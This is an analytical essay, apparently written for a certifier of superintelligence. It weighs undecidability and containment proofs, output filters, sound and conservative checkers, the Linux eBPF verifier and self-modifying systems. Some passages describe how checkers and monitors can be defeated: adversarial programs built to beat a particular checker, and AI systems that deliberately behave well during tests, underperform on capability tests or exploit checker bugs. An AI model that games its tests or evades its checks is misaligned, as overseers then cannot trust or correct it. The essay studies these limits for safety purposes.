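Lynch recalls that some leading researchers "couldn't quite believe it was true" when they saw the 1985 result on agreement, and went over the proof several times. Hagen Völzer published a different proof in 2004. Bisping (2016), in *Mechanical Verification of a Constructive Proof for FLP*, checked Völzer's proof with a proof assistant and filled in gaps. A proof assistant is a program that tests each step against the rules of logic. The theorem therefore almost certainly follows from its premises.

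Von Neumann's argument received much less scrutiny. In a 1993 passage quoted by Dieks, Mermin wondered whether the people who appealed to the proof had ever studied it. Von Neumann was a famous mathematician, and Hermann's objection seems to have gone almost unnoticed for decades. A certifier should therefore ask who has worked through an argument, not just who has cited it, and look for objections from outside the field's leading group.

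A proof assistant would not have caught von Neumann's mistake, because his conclusion follows from his four assumptions and the software cannot check whether those assumptions are true of electrons. It also cannot check an argument that nobody has stated precisely. Lynch (1989) writes that an impossibility proof "makes no sense at all without rigorous description". By that standard, many arguments about superintelligence are not proofs, although they may still be good reasons for caution.

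It also helps to know whether the people who claim something is impossible have seriously tried to do it. Lynch says her intuitions about which problems are solvable have been wrong about half the time, so she and her colleagues alternated between looking for a method and looking for a proof that none exists. They once tried to prove that computers need a certain amount of shared memory to take turns fairly. Their proofs kept failing, and by studying why, they found a method that needed only about half as much.

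The certifier's staff can do much of this checking, since most of it is finding reviews, replies and rival proofs. They need outside specialists to put an argument into a form a proof assistant can check.

### Sorting the impossibility results about AI

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey covers several dozen impossibility results relevant to AI and sorts them into five kinds by what makes the task impossible. A certifier who knows which kind a result belongs to has a good idea of what to ask first.

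| Kind of result | What makes the task impossible | Example | What to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | No single procedure or set of axioms settles every case. | The halting problem | Does anyone need to settle every case? |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data, so more data does not help. | The same behaviour fits many combinations of what a person wants and how they plan. | What extra assumptions would separate the causes, and are they true? |
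| Induction | Many different rules fit any limited set of observations. | Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well. | Are all those problems equally likely in the real world? |
| Trade-offs | Several desirable properties conflict. | Arrow's theorem, on which no voting system has every property that people want | Which property could people give up? |
| Intractability | The answer exists, but finding it takes too much time or memory. | Simple neural networks have extreme difficulty learning some functions. | Do the cases that matter include the hard ones? |

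The survey also marks whether each result has a proof. Yampolskiy co-wrote the survey, yet it lists his uncontrollability result as proven only "under degenerate conditions", and not rigorously. It marks the claim that people cannot reliably interrupt an intelligent agent "no", because the existing results hold only under limited assumptions.

In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can ever have a 100% guarantee of safety but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". They don't demonstrate such a guarantee for a superintelligence or specify how high a probability would be enough. They list as fully proven the claim that people cannot contain a superintelligence by recognising harmful intent in advance. The proof draws on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about whether a program stops to almost any question about what a program does.

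## Testing the argument that harm is undecidable

*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Manuel Alfonseca, Iyad Rahwan and four colleagues, makes the best-known formal argument for the claim in its title. It appeared as a preprint in 2016 and, in revised form, in a journal in 2021. Its central proof is short and correct, but it concerns a checker that must work for every possible program, and a certifier has to judge only the program that somebody proposes to build.

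### The proof

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligence as a machine that runs a program R on an input D. The input is the state of the world, and the machine acts on the world according to the program's output. They define two functions. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D will harm humans, and "false" if it won't. Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm returns "true" and allows it otherwise.

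The proof needs one more program, HaltHarm, which takes any program T and any input I:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans() stands for any routine that finishes in a finite time and is certain to hurt someone, such as one that opens the floodgates of a dam above a town. Running T on I hurts nobody, because T has no contact with the outside world. If T stops, the computer goes on to run HarmHumans() and the town floods, but if T never stops, the computer never reaches that line. So HaltHarm does harm if and only if T stops on I.

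Now suppose that someone has written a Harm function that always finishes and is always right. It would take one more line to solve the halting problem:

```
Halts(T, I):
    return Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I))
```

If T counts down from I to zero and I is 3, T stops, so Harm must return "true". If I is −1, T runs forever, so Harm must return "false". These cases are easy, but Harm would have to be right about every program and input, and Turing proved that no procedure can do that. So there is no such Harm function, and no such Control function either, because anyone could work out Harm's answer by seeing whether Control blocked the run.

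Simulating HaltHarm on an isolated computer can show that it is harmful if the simulated town floods, but as long as the town stays dry, the simulation can't rule out a later flood. Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that any solution would have to simulate the program. Their proof doesn't depend on this claim, which is false for many programs. For example, a checker can approve a program with no loops and no harmful instructions just by reading it.

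### Rice's theorem and recognising superintelligence

The proof would still work if HarmHumans() stood for almost any other behaviour. Rice (1953) had already proved this more general result, now called Rice's theorem, in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can tell for every program whether it has the property.

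Take the property of correctly identifying prime numbers, and let Q be a program that has it. Someone could write a new program that runs T on I, throws away the result, and then does whatever Q does. If T stops, the new program identifies primes. If T never stops, the new program never answers anything. A checker that could always tell which programs identify primes would therefore solve the halting problem. (For a property that a program with no output would have, the proof uses a Q that lacks the property.)

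Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to claim that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". This would matter for the ban even if control were possible, since officials cannot enforce a ban on something they cannot recognise. But they describe the theorem as covering any property that some programs have and others lack, which is too broad. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives the counterexample of having exactly ten internal states, which anyone can check by counting. Rice's theorem does not cover this property because the number of states concerns how a program works, and the theorem applies only to what a program computes.

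Fox argues that intelligence depends partly on how a program works, because speed matters. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, even if the answers were the same. A superintelligence must beat humans at tasks such as bullet chess, where each player has a minute or two for the whole game. If speed is part of the definition, Rice's theorem does not show that superintelligence is undecidable.

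Fox has found a gap, but a variation on HaltHarm closes it. Suppose a fast superintelligent program exists, and someone adds a routine that runs one more step of T on I each day. If T ever stops, the program answers every later question with nonsense. It stays superintelligent only if T never stops, so no procedure can tell for every program whether it will stay superintelligent forever.

Officials enforcing a ban would not need to know that. They could give a machine many tasks and compare its results with those of the best humans. This test could miss a machine that did badly on purpose, but that problem is unrelated to Rice's theorem.

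### No checker for every program, or no proof for this one

The theorem about harm excludes one function that is right about all programs. Many individual programs are still easy to judge. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made this objection in February 2021, the month after the journal version appeared. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints a short message and then finishes:

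```
print "I am not dangerous"
```

Anyone who reads this line can see that the program is safe, because it contains no other instruction. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but schoolchildren can still follow a proof of Pythagoras' theorem.

Other short programs are much harder to judge. This one adds a harmful last line to the search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture:

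```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
HarmHumans()
```

The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true and harmful if it is false. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, but a larger number could be one. Nobody yet knows whether the program is safe, but that doesn't make the question undecidable, because a proof of the conjecture would settle it.

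Such a proof may not exist. Assume that the usual axioms of mathematics prove nothing false. If they could also prove that a program runs forever whenever it does, someone could run T on I while another computer listed every valid proof. Eventually either T would stop or a proof that it never stops would appear. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so some programs must run forever although the axioms cannot prove it. Putting HarmHumans() after one of them gives a program that is safe but that nobody can prove safe from those axioms. Goldbach's conjecture might be a case like this, though nobody has shown that it is.

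So an individual program may be impossible to prove safe or unsafe from a given set of axioms, but a certifier doesn't have to approve it, and the developer can change it. Adding a line that stops the Goldbach program when n reaches 10¹⁸ would make it safe, because computers have already checked every number it would try and found no counterexample. The developer would lose little by this change unless they need the search to go on forever.

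Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar concession when they discuss busy beavers. A busy beaver is a program for a very simple computer that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before stopping. No single procedure identifies busy beavers of every size, but for each size there is a procedure that works. These procedures must get more complicated without limit as the size grows. The journal version mentions about 40 programs with five internal states that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge determined whether each five-state program stops and checked its proof with a proof assistant.

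Alfonseca and colleagues infer that a superintelligence would be even harder to judge because it would be so much larger. It probably would be harder, but size is only part of the reason. A program with a million lines that each print a word is easy to judge. Busy beavers are hard to judge because people search for the small programs with the strangest behaviour. CSER observes that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort".

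### Whether a superintelligence counts as an arbitrary program

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection that a superintelligence is just one program. They assume that it must be able to simulate any other program, and that its programming language includes an operation that harms humans. They conclude that a superintelligence is in effect every program, so deciding whether it is harmful would require deciding that for all programs.

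The argument has some merit. Suppose that a fixed program R reads its messages, runs any program it finds in them, and follows the message's instructions for using the result. Someone could send it a program T and its input I, with the instruction to open the floodgates if T stops. No procedure can tell for every message whether R will do harm, because the messages can contain any of the programs covered by Turing's proof. The argument can't be dismissed just because R is one particular program, since R will receive inputs that nobody chose in advance.

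However, being able to run any program is different from being willing to run it and act on the result. CSER replies that engineers could build a superintelligence that does not execute arbitrary programs, and that it wouldn't need to execute them to solve the problems people care about. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is a universal machine. A dam engineer could therefore run T by hand, but it doesn't follow that she would open the floodgates if T stopped. Her employer would need to know something about her to predict that she wouldn't, but wouldn't need to know anything about T.

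The same is true of machines. A computer that can run any program but can only display the results on a screen is as universal as one that controls a dam's floodgates, but it can't open them. Harm is undecidable in the way the proof requires only if a system's harmful actions depend on the outcome of calculations that could be anything and could run forever. A superintelligence might work this way, but the definition of superintelligence doesn't require it.

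CSER does not describe a design that avoids the problem. Its reply was also easier to accept in 2021 than it is now, because today's AI agents routinely write new programs and run them. Their developers can limit how long each program runs and what it can affect, but the theorem does not address whether those limits would hold against a superintelligence. A system that rewrites its own program raises further difficulties.

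Alfonseca and colleagues also say that formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove that a program behaves as intended, cannot help with superintelligence. They argue that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would take the state of the world as input and use a programming language in which people can write any program. The point about the language is weak, because we can sometimes verify a particular program even if its language allows any program to be written. Similarly, we can read a particular English letter and see that it contains no threat, even though people can write threats in English. CSER notes that researchers have verified an operating system, which is not a trivial program. The point about the world is stronger, because nobody knows how to write down everything that a superintelligence might encounter, or exactly what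 counts as harm.

The proof does not depend on that difficulty. Harm receives a complete description of the input, and Alfonseca and colleagues assume that someone has defined harm precisely. A real certifier would have neither the description nor the definition. These gaps may be a much greater obstacle than undecidability, but the proof assumes the missing information is available, so it cannot show that nobody will ever overcome them.

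### Errors, deadlines and ordinary software

The journal version also concedes, as the preprint does not, that people will at best have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. So if the consensus condition tolerates rare failures, the argument does not show that the condition is impossible to meet. Even this concession may not go far enough, because a conservative checker errs only by refusing harmless programs. The Control function, by contrast, must also allow every harmless run.

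Whether a given program will cause harm on a known input is decidable if the question has a time limit. For a limit of a hundred years, a perfect simulation of the program's first hundred years of running would settle it. The simulation might take a century, and nobody could give it the full state of the world. Those are serious practical problems, but they don't follow from Turing's proof.

The argument also applies to ordinary software, since HaltHarm is a two-line program with no intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, and that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't lead to nuclear war. They say people are still confident, for practical purposes, that their phones are not among the troublesome cases. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and they may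 well be right. But their reason is that systems that learn are harder to predict, which is a separate argument and needs its own evidence.

Few people dispute the proof, which uses a method that computer science students learn. CSER accepts it and notes that its core goes back to Rice. People disagree about what follows from it. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* counts the halting problem among results that "collectively prove the impossibility of AI containment". Haider reasons that a superintelligence is at least as complex as any program, so nobody can decide whether it will do harm. This applies a result about a class of programs to one program in the class, and the Goldbach program with a stopping point shows why that inference fails.

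Some publicity for the result was just as broad. IMDEA Networks (2016), a research institute in Madrid where one of the co-authors works, published a press article saying it "would not be feasible to make sure that [an AI] won't ever cause harm". The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* quotes Rahwan calling the containment algorithm "unusable". That is fair if the algorithm must be right in every case, but by that standard antivirus software would be unusable too.

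### What a certifier may infer

A certifier can infer that nobody will ever build a tool that can correctly classify every AI system as "harmful" or "harmless". If a legislature required such a tool before lifting the ban, the ban would be permanent, as would a ban on spreadsheets with the same condition.

A certifier cannot conclude from the undecidability argument that a proposed superintelligence is impossible to prove safe. Anyone who claims this has to point to a feature of that system, such as that it will run any program it receives and act on the result. The certifier also cannot conclude that a proof of safety exists. CSER warns that complex programs can still have unintended consequences and that this is a great potential source of risk.

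The theorem does give a certifier a reason to put the burden of proof on developers, because checking a safety argument that comes with a system is far easier than finding one for an arbitrary system. Fox quotes Stuart Russell's remark that people would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligent machine that arrived from outer space, but that fortunately they decide what to build.

Fox worries that a certifier might face something almost as opaque as a machine from space, because developers do not write today's most advanced systems line by line and understand little of how they work. But that opacity comes from how people currently build AI, and Turing's proof gives no reason to think they could never build it differently.

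## Finding out what a checker can still guarantee

No checker can judge every program correctly, so engineers who want a guarantee have to give something up. They can restrict which systems they build, limit how long a system runs, or let the checker reject some safe systems. Computer scientists can often say quite precisely what is lost in each case.

### Building from proved parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will behave as intended. They argue that developers should start with a few components that they have proved to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that they have proved will preserve it, rather than build arbitrary systems and try to check them afterwards. Every system built this way would have the property,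 and there are infinitely many such systems.

Their main example is the property of always finishing. One layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it always finishes, and so does a stack of a hundred layers. If a network always finishes, questions about its answers are decidable, because someone could in principle run it on every possible input and check each answer. But nobody could do this in practice, because an input of L bits has 2^L possible values. For an input of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, a computer that checked a billion inputs a second would need about 40 trillion years.

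Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the system's answers as it runs. The filter uses a judge, a program that reads an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. If the judge returns "false", the filter replaces the output with a stock answer that the judge accepts. The judge checks each output before it leaves the system, so nobody has to predict what the network will do. This guarantees that users receive only outputs the judge accepts, for any network that always finishes running. However, filtering requires more computing for every answer, and users lose some answers that would have been useful.

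This guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written one. Writing one is easy for some properties. If a network is supposed to output a probability, the filter only has to force each number to lie between 0 and 1. Nobody has a comparable rule for harm. Some AI companies already block harmful outputs with filters, but Melo and colleagues point out that these filters are trained networks too, and nobody has proved them correct. A judge that looks at one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up, for example by approving a thousand payments of £99 because each is under a £100 limit.

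AI agents make this worse, because an agent calls its model repeatedly and nothing ensures that the loop will end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They would allow only about 32 final states, so that specialists could examine each one. They also suggest giving the agent a goal that penalizes continuing more and more, until the penalty outweighs any possible reward. This is much weaker than a counter because it works only if the agent pursues the goal its developers gave it, which is what the check was meant to establish.

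The title of Melo and colleagues' article claims too much. Even for programs that always finish, it can be undecidable whether a program follows a rule on infinitely many inputs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a counterexample. Puzzle is a program that may or may not ever stop. A second program takes a number n, runs Puzzle for n steps, and outputs 1 if Puzzle has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. The second program always finishes, but it outputs 0 for every n only if Puzzle never stops. Melo and colleagues avoid this problem in their own example because the inputs have a fixed length. They also say that a system that always halts may still be misaligned, and that their article restates known theorems and reports no experiments.

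### What watching can confirm

Pérez-Acle's paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026, so few people can have checked it yet. He reports using AI systems, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, to help with the proofs and code. But the ideas it builds on are mostly decades old, and the main arguments are short enough for a reader to follow.

He imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper enforces three rules:

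- The program never opens a certain safe.
- The program publishes the same report whichever of two secret memos it has read.
- The program eventually answers every customer.

The gatekeeper must back each verdict with evidence that a computer can check in finite time. Such evidence may not always exist.

For the safe, every violation has checkable evidence, because anyone can run the program until the safe opens. But not every program that complies has such evidence. A program that runs Puzzle and then opens the safe, like HaltHarm with a safe in place of the dam, complies only if Puzzle never stops, and no system of checkable evidence covers every program that runs forever.

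Secrecy is harder to check, because a program can leak without leaving evidence. Suppose a program publishes "done" at once if it has read the first memo. If it has read the second, it runs Puzzle and publishes "done" only if Puzzle stops. If Puzzle never stops, the two reports differ, so the program breaks the rule. But nobody watching the blank report can be sure that "done" won't appear later. Compliance can be just as hard to confirm, since a program that runs Puzzle and then publishes the memo keeps the secret only if Puzzle never stops.

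Watching a program also can't confirm that it has broken the rule about customers, or that it complies. A customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow. And a program could run Puzzle for n steps when customer number n arrives, and answer only if Puzzle is still going. That program answers everyone only if Puzzle never stops, and however many customers it has answered, Puzzle may still stop later.

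| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Never reveal which memo it read | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |

Coin flips do not help a checker, although they helped the bank's computers to agree. Pérez-Acle shows that if a randomised checker had at least a two-thirds chance of giving the right verdict on any given program, someone could turn it into an ordinary checker that was always right.

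He also works out which rules about visible behaviour can be confirmed by evidence. These are the rules that a finite record of what the program has done can settle, whatever it does later. He therefore advises rule-writers to require a visible action, such as publishing a signed statement before the program acts. This is sensible advice for an auditor, but it helps a certifier only a little. People who want a safe superintelligence mostly want it never to do certain things, and a superintelligence could publish the statement and then do serious harm.

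### What a time limit buys

A time limit of T steps makes all three rules decidable, as it did for harm, because the gatekeeper can run each program for that long and see what happens. (For the rule about customers, it also needs a limit on how many there are.) One might hope that a clever gatekeeper could read the program and reach a verdict sooner. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right cannot do much better than this, using a program that does the opposite of whatever the gatekeeper predicts:

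```
Contrary(T):
    run the checker on the question:
        "Does Contrary open the safe within T steps?"
    if the checker returns "no":
        open the safe
```

Contrary contains a copy of the checker and can reproduce its own text, a standard programming trick, so it can run the checker on itself. It opens the safe after a "no" and leaves it shut after a "yes", so any verdict that arrives in time for Contrary to act on it is wrong. The checker can be right only if it takes so long that Contrary runs out of time before it can act. It must therefore take about T steps, a figure that is approximate because running one program inside another adds some work.

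So in the worst case, a check that is always correct takes roughly as long as running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. That is acceptable if the program will run for an hour. If people want a superintelligence to run for thirty years, the check could take decades too.

The same reasoning applies to the argument that undecidability is irrelevant because real computers have finite memory. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m different states. If it has not opened the safe after 2^m steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. This makes the rule decidable, but a computer with only 300 bits of memory can have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle shows that for some programs an always-correct checker needs roughly that many steps.

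### A list that contains enough

Contrary is a problem for a gatekeeper that must give the right verdict on every program, but few gatekeepers need to do that. Pérez-Acle separates the programs that the gatekeeper must admit (O, for obligatory) from all those it may admit (P, for permitted). The gatekeeper succeeds if it has a list A that a computer can check and that includes everything in O and nothing outside P (O ⊆ A ⊆ P).

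Suppose a company only needs programs that load a number and return it. The gatekeeper can recognise these programs from their text, and they all obey the three rules, so A can consist of these programs alone. The gatekeeper will reject countless other safe programs, but the company doesn't need them. But if the company wants every safe program, O is the same as P and no such list exists.

Simple lists exclude a larger share of the systems that obey a rule as those systems get more complicated. Pérez-Acle examined every machine of a certain type with three, four or five internal states. For the rule about the safe, his list contained only machines that had no instruction for opening it. The list admitted 71.9% of the three-state machines that obeyed the rule, but only 47.3% of the five-state ones. For secrecy, the share admitted by a similar list fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. These machines are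 small enough to classify exactly, so the losses come from the crudeness of the lists, not from undecidability, and a better list would admit more.

The Statement on Superintelligence names no system that a certifier must ever admit. In Pérez-Acle's terms, O is empty, so a certifier who refuses everything makes no mistake. Anyone who wants the ban to be able to end has to say which useful systems should pass, then show that those systems fit on a checkable list with nothing dangerous on it. The theorem establishes that such a list is enough, but not whether any superintelligence could be on it.

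### Random programs and hostile ones

To find out how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, with between 4 and 24 instructions each. About 1.6% of them were unsafe. A gatekeeper that watched for 8 steps caught every unsafe program of 4 instructions, but missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs of 24 instructions. Watching for 16 steps reduced that share to 2.9%, and 32 steps to 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. These figures leave out programs whose behaviour he could not establish, which may include some of the hardest cases.

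In another experiment he set eight checkers against programs like Contrary, each written to defeat one particular checker, with eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full time was right at every limit. The other seven were wrong at every limit. One of them ran the program for half the time, another searched its text for the instruction to open the safe, and another refused everything. (Refusing was wrong because the program it refused never opened the safe.)

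A 128-step test therefore looks perfect on random programs but fails on a program that waits until step 129. As with viruses, the error rate on ordinary programs means little if someone is looking for the gatekeeper's mistakes, and a superintelligence might need to find only one. A superintelligence being tested could also be one of the rare programs that the gatekeeper misjudges, either because it deliberately behaves well during the test or because its developers unintentionally trained it to.

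Contrary defeats checkers that must answer quickly and must never refuse a safe program, but not conservative checkers, which may refuse safe programs. Contrary opens the safe only if the checker clears it, so it is harmless when refused. Pérez-Acle wrote a program like Contrary to defeat each of four sound checkers. No checker cleared the program written to defeat it, and none of the programs opened the safe in 100,000 steps. The gatekeeper did lose the use of some safe programs.

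However intelligent a system is, it cannot find a program that breaks the rules and still passes a sound checker, because no such program exists. It could still exploit a mistake in the checker's code, or do something harmful that the rules fail to forbid. So the guarantee depends on whether people can build a sound checker and write the right rules.

### A conservative checker in Linux

People already use conservative checkers for important work. The kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, controls the rest of the computer. Users can add small programs to it, called eBPF programs, for tasks such as filtering network traffic. Because a mistake in one could crash the whole machine, a part of the kernel called the verifier examines each program and refuses any that it cannot prove safe.

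eBPF Docs' *Verifier* gives "safe" a fairly precise meaning, with requirements such as finishing within a reasonable time and not reading arbitrary memory. The verifier follows every path through the program, tracking the values each number could have. It rejects the program if this takes more than a million instructions. It used to reject any program with a loop, but now accepts loops only if it can show that they end.

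The verifier also refuses programs that are obviously fine to a human reader. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes one that writes two records into a space of 800 bytes. If the first record takes up u bytes, the second starts at byte u and may take up at most 800 − u, so it can never go past byte 800. But the verifier tracks the range of each number separately and does not record that the second record's maximum length depends on where it starts. It calculates that the record could start as late as byte 800 and be as long as 800 bytes, which would take it to byte 1,600, so it refuses the program.

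Programmers spend a lot of effort getting round such refusals. In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) found 72 changes to popular eBPF projects that programmers had made only because the verifier refused safe code. In 27 of these, they had to split up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of another system wrote seven programs when they needed only two.

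Working around a verifier's limits can weaken its guarantee. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) warns that developers have been adding "escape hatches", ready-made kernel functions that let programs do things those limits would otherwise prevent, but that also bypass the verifier's safety guarantees. A certifier of superintelligence should expect far stronger pressure to allow exceptions, because a company whose system was refused could lose a fortune.

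### Programs that arrive with a proof

Proof-carrying code is one way to refuse fewer safe programs. Whoever submits a program also submits a proof that it is safe, so the checker doesn't have to find one. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed adding this to the eBPF verifier. For the program with two records, the proof assumes that the second record goes past byte 800 and derives a contradiction, because u + (800 − u) is exactly 800. Cai and colleagues wrote this proof as 33 small steps that the kernel can check.

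Sun reported that the verifier could accept 403 of 512 previously rejected programs once they came with proofs. In *Re*, a reply on the kernel developers' mailing list, Starovoitov (2025) asked why Sun's online collection held about 1,500 files when the reported test used only 512. The exact success rate is therefore uncertain, but the method clearly gets many safe programs accepted that would otherwise be rejected. Some safe programs will still be rejected because they have no proof that the checker would accept.

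Accepting a proof from someone you don't trust still requires trusting the program that checks it. The proof checker that came with Sun's design was about 5,000 lines long, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. It accepted some steps without checking them, and some of its rules for rewriting formulas were wrong. Cai and colleagues showed that an attacker could forge a proof to get an unsafe program into the kernel. They then wrote a faster replacement and used a proof assistant to prove that it never accepts a false proof.

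Yampolskiy's argument that every verifier needs another verifier applies here too. The proof about the new checker is only as reliable as the compiler that translates the checker's code, the part of the eBPF verifier that states what each proof must show, and the researchers' description of computer arithmetic. Any of these could contain errors. But people need to examine them only once to gain confidence in every program that passes, so the regress can stop at a few components that many experts have studied. That would satisfy a certifier who tolerates a small risk, but not one who demands certainty.

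Linux is a less encouraging example when the author of the program is hostile. Jia and colleagues write that eBPF's checks are there to catch programming errors, and that its developers no longer aim to make it safe for untrusted users. The verifier is large and changes often, and *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that a logical bug in it could let malicious programs through. Cai and colleagues designed their proof checker to withstand forged proofs, but it still relies on the rest of the verifier. A certifier who wanted to use a conservative checker on a superintelligence would need it to withstand an author more capable than any human attacker. The checker would also have to examine a much larger program, for harms that nobody has yet defined as precisely as a write past byte 800.

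## Testing arguments from self-modification and from the limits of testing

The undecidability argument is much weaker when a certifier has only one program to judge, but two other problems remain. First, a superintelligence might rewrite itself after the certifier approves it, and the approval would not cover the new version. Language models already rewrite the software that runs them as agents, according to the survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*. Second, the certifier may have no evidence except how the system behaved in tests.

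### Whether a certificate survives the next change

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a single-author preprint from June, models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. A program keeps its safety status if it and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and a program that never answers counts as unsafe and stays unsafe under the rule, then no procedure can identify all the programs that keep their status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping this status.

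He then concludes that even someone who knows the current program is safe has no general way to tell whether the next one will be. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rule replaces each program with one that answers no input except possibly 0. The next program is therefore always unsafe, and no calculation is needed to know this. Whether the current program is safe is undecidable, but Rice had already covered that.

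A weaker version of the conclusion is true. Self-modification brings back the halting problem for a certifier who must approve, in advance, a rule for changing the program that could turn it into any other program. Suppose today's program stores another program, T, and does nothing with it, while tomorrow's version will run T and open a dam's floodgates if T halts. Today's program is harmless whatever T is, but no procedure can tell for every T whether tomorrow's will be.

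Few certifiers would need to approve such a rule. Gumbau Mezquita claims that only systems that have stopped changing what they compute, which he calls narrow, can keep a certificate automatically. A translation program that adds one word to its dictionary every night and has no instruction for operating floodgates is a counterexample. Today's version cannot open the floodgates, and adding a word never gives it the means to, which proves that no future version can open them either. He accepts that his theorem may not apply if developers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, though the system would lose some capacity to improve itself. He would not call such a system general, because he defines generality to include unrestricted self-modification, but the Statement's definition of superintelligence does not include it.

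Another approach is to give a system no reason to make harmful changes to itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) defines goals for idealised agents and proves that every optimal plan for those goals leaves the agent's way of choosing actions essentially unchanged.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one AI to supervise another leads to an endless regress, because a supervisor that can audit a general system must itself be general and so needs its own supervisor. His theorem assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself, but a supervisor need not do so, however powerful it is. He also says that a weaker supervisor would see only a finite part of the system's behaviour and could miss the rest. This is true of a supervisor that only observes behaviour, but one that reads the program and finds no instruction for opening the floodgates learns something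 about the system's behaviour on every input. A supervisor that checks proofs can also be far simpler than the system that wrote them.

### Every finite machine, or this one

Real computers are finite, so Melo and colleagues hoped to avoid undecidability by using machines that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list every statement of first-order logic, a standard formal language, that is true of all finite structures.

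The proof relies on the fact that no procedure can solve the halting problem. For any program T, one can write a statement describing a complete run of T that ends with T stopping. Some finite table of the computer's memory at each step fits this description exactly when T stops, so "no finite table fits this description" is true exactly when T runs forever. A procedure that listed all such truths would eventually identify every program that never stops. Running the programs would identify those that do stop, so the two methods together would solve the halting problem.

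It follows that no procedure can determine, for every safety claim, whether the claim holds on all finite computers. But a certifier judges a system that runs in particular data centres. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an exhaustive search can determine whether a claim holds on any one fixed machine. Such a search can also cover all machines up to a given size, because there are finitely many. He objects that the guarantee must also cover whatever configuration the system's self-modification produces next. This objection is reasonable if the system can acquire hardware without limit, but a certifier could refuse to approve such a system.

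It may still be possible to prove a particular claim for machines of every size. For example, a program that cannot open the floodgates will leave them shut on any computer, however large.

The amount of computation required is a more serious obstacle. An exhaustive search is infeasible for any realistic machine, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that no fast method is likely to exist for the worst cases. A certifier who wants a proof therefore needs a system whose design makes one possible.

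### Changes that arrive with a proof

Proof-carrying code could also cover self-modification, if the system may adopt only changes whose proofs an approved checker accepts. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design of this kind in 2003, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only after proving that the new version will do better. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a gate, like any conservative checker, must refuse infinitely many good changes, because a computer can list all the improvements that have proofs but not all the real ones. Someone worried about catastrophe can accept missing some improvements.

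Developers today mostly choose changes by test score instead. Earlier methods for building coding agents that edit their own code favoured the versions with the best benchmark results. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that a good result was an unreliable guide to how much an agent could improve itself later.

Moser and colleagues prove that choosing updates by test score can also make a system steadily worse. A program might solve ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. An update then makes it solve one task quickly and stop solving another. Its score rises to 1, but it can now solve only nine tasks, even with enough time. After five such updates, it scores 5 and can solve only five tasks. Every update passed the test, and nobody was trying to cheat. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

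### The Löbian obstacle

Another difficulty arises if the system itself must prove that its successors are safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises it. They imagined a series of agents, each of which takes an action, such as building the next agent, only when it can prove that the action meets some requirement.

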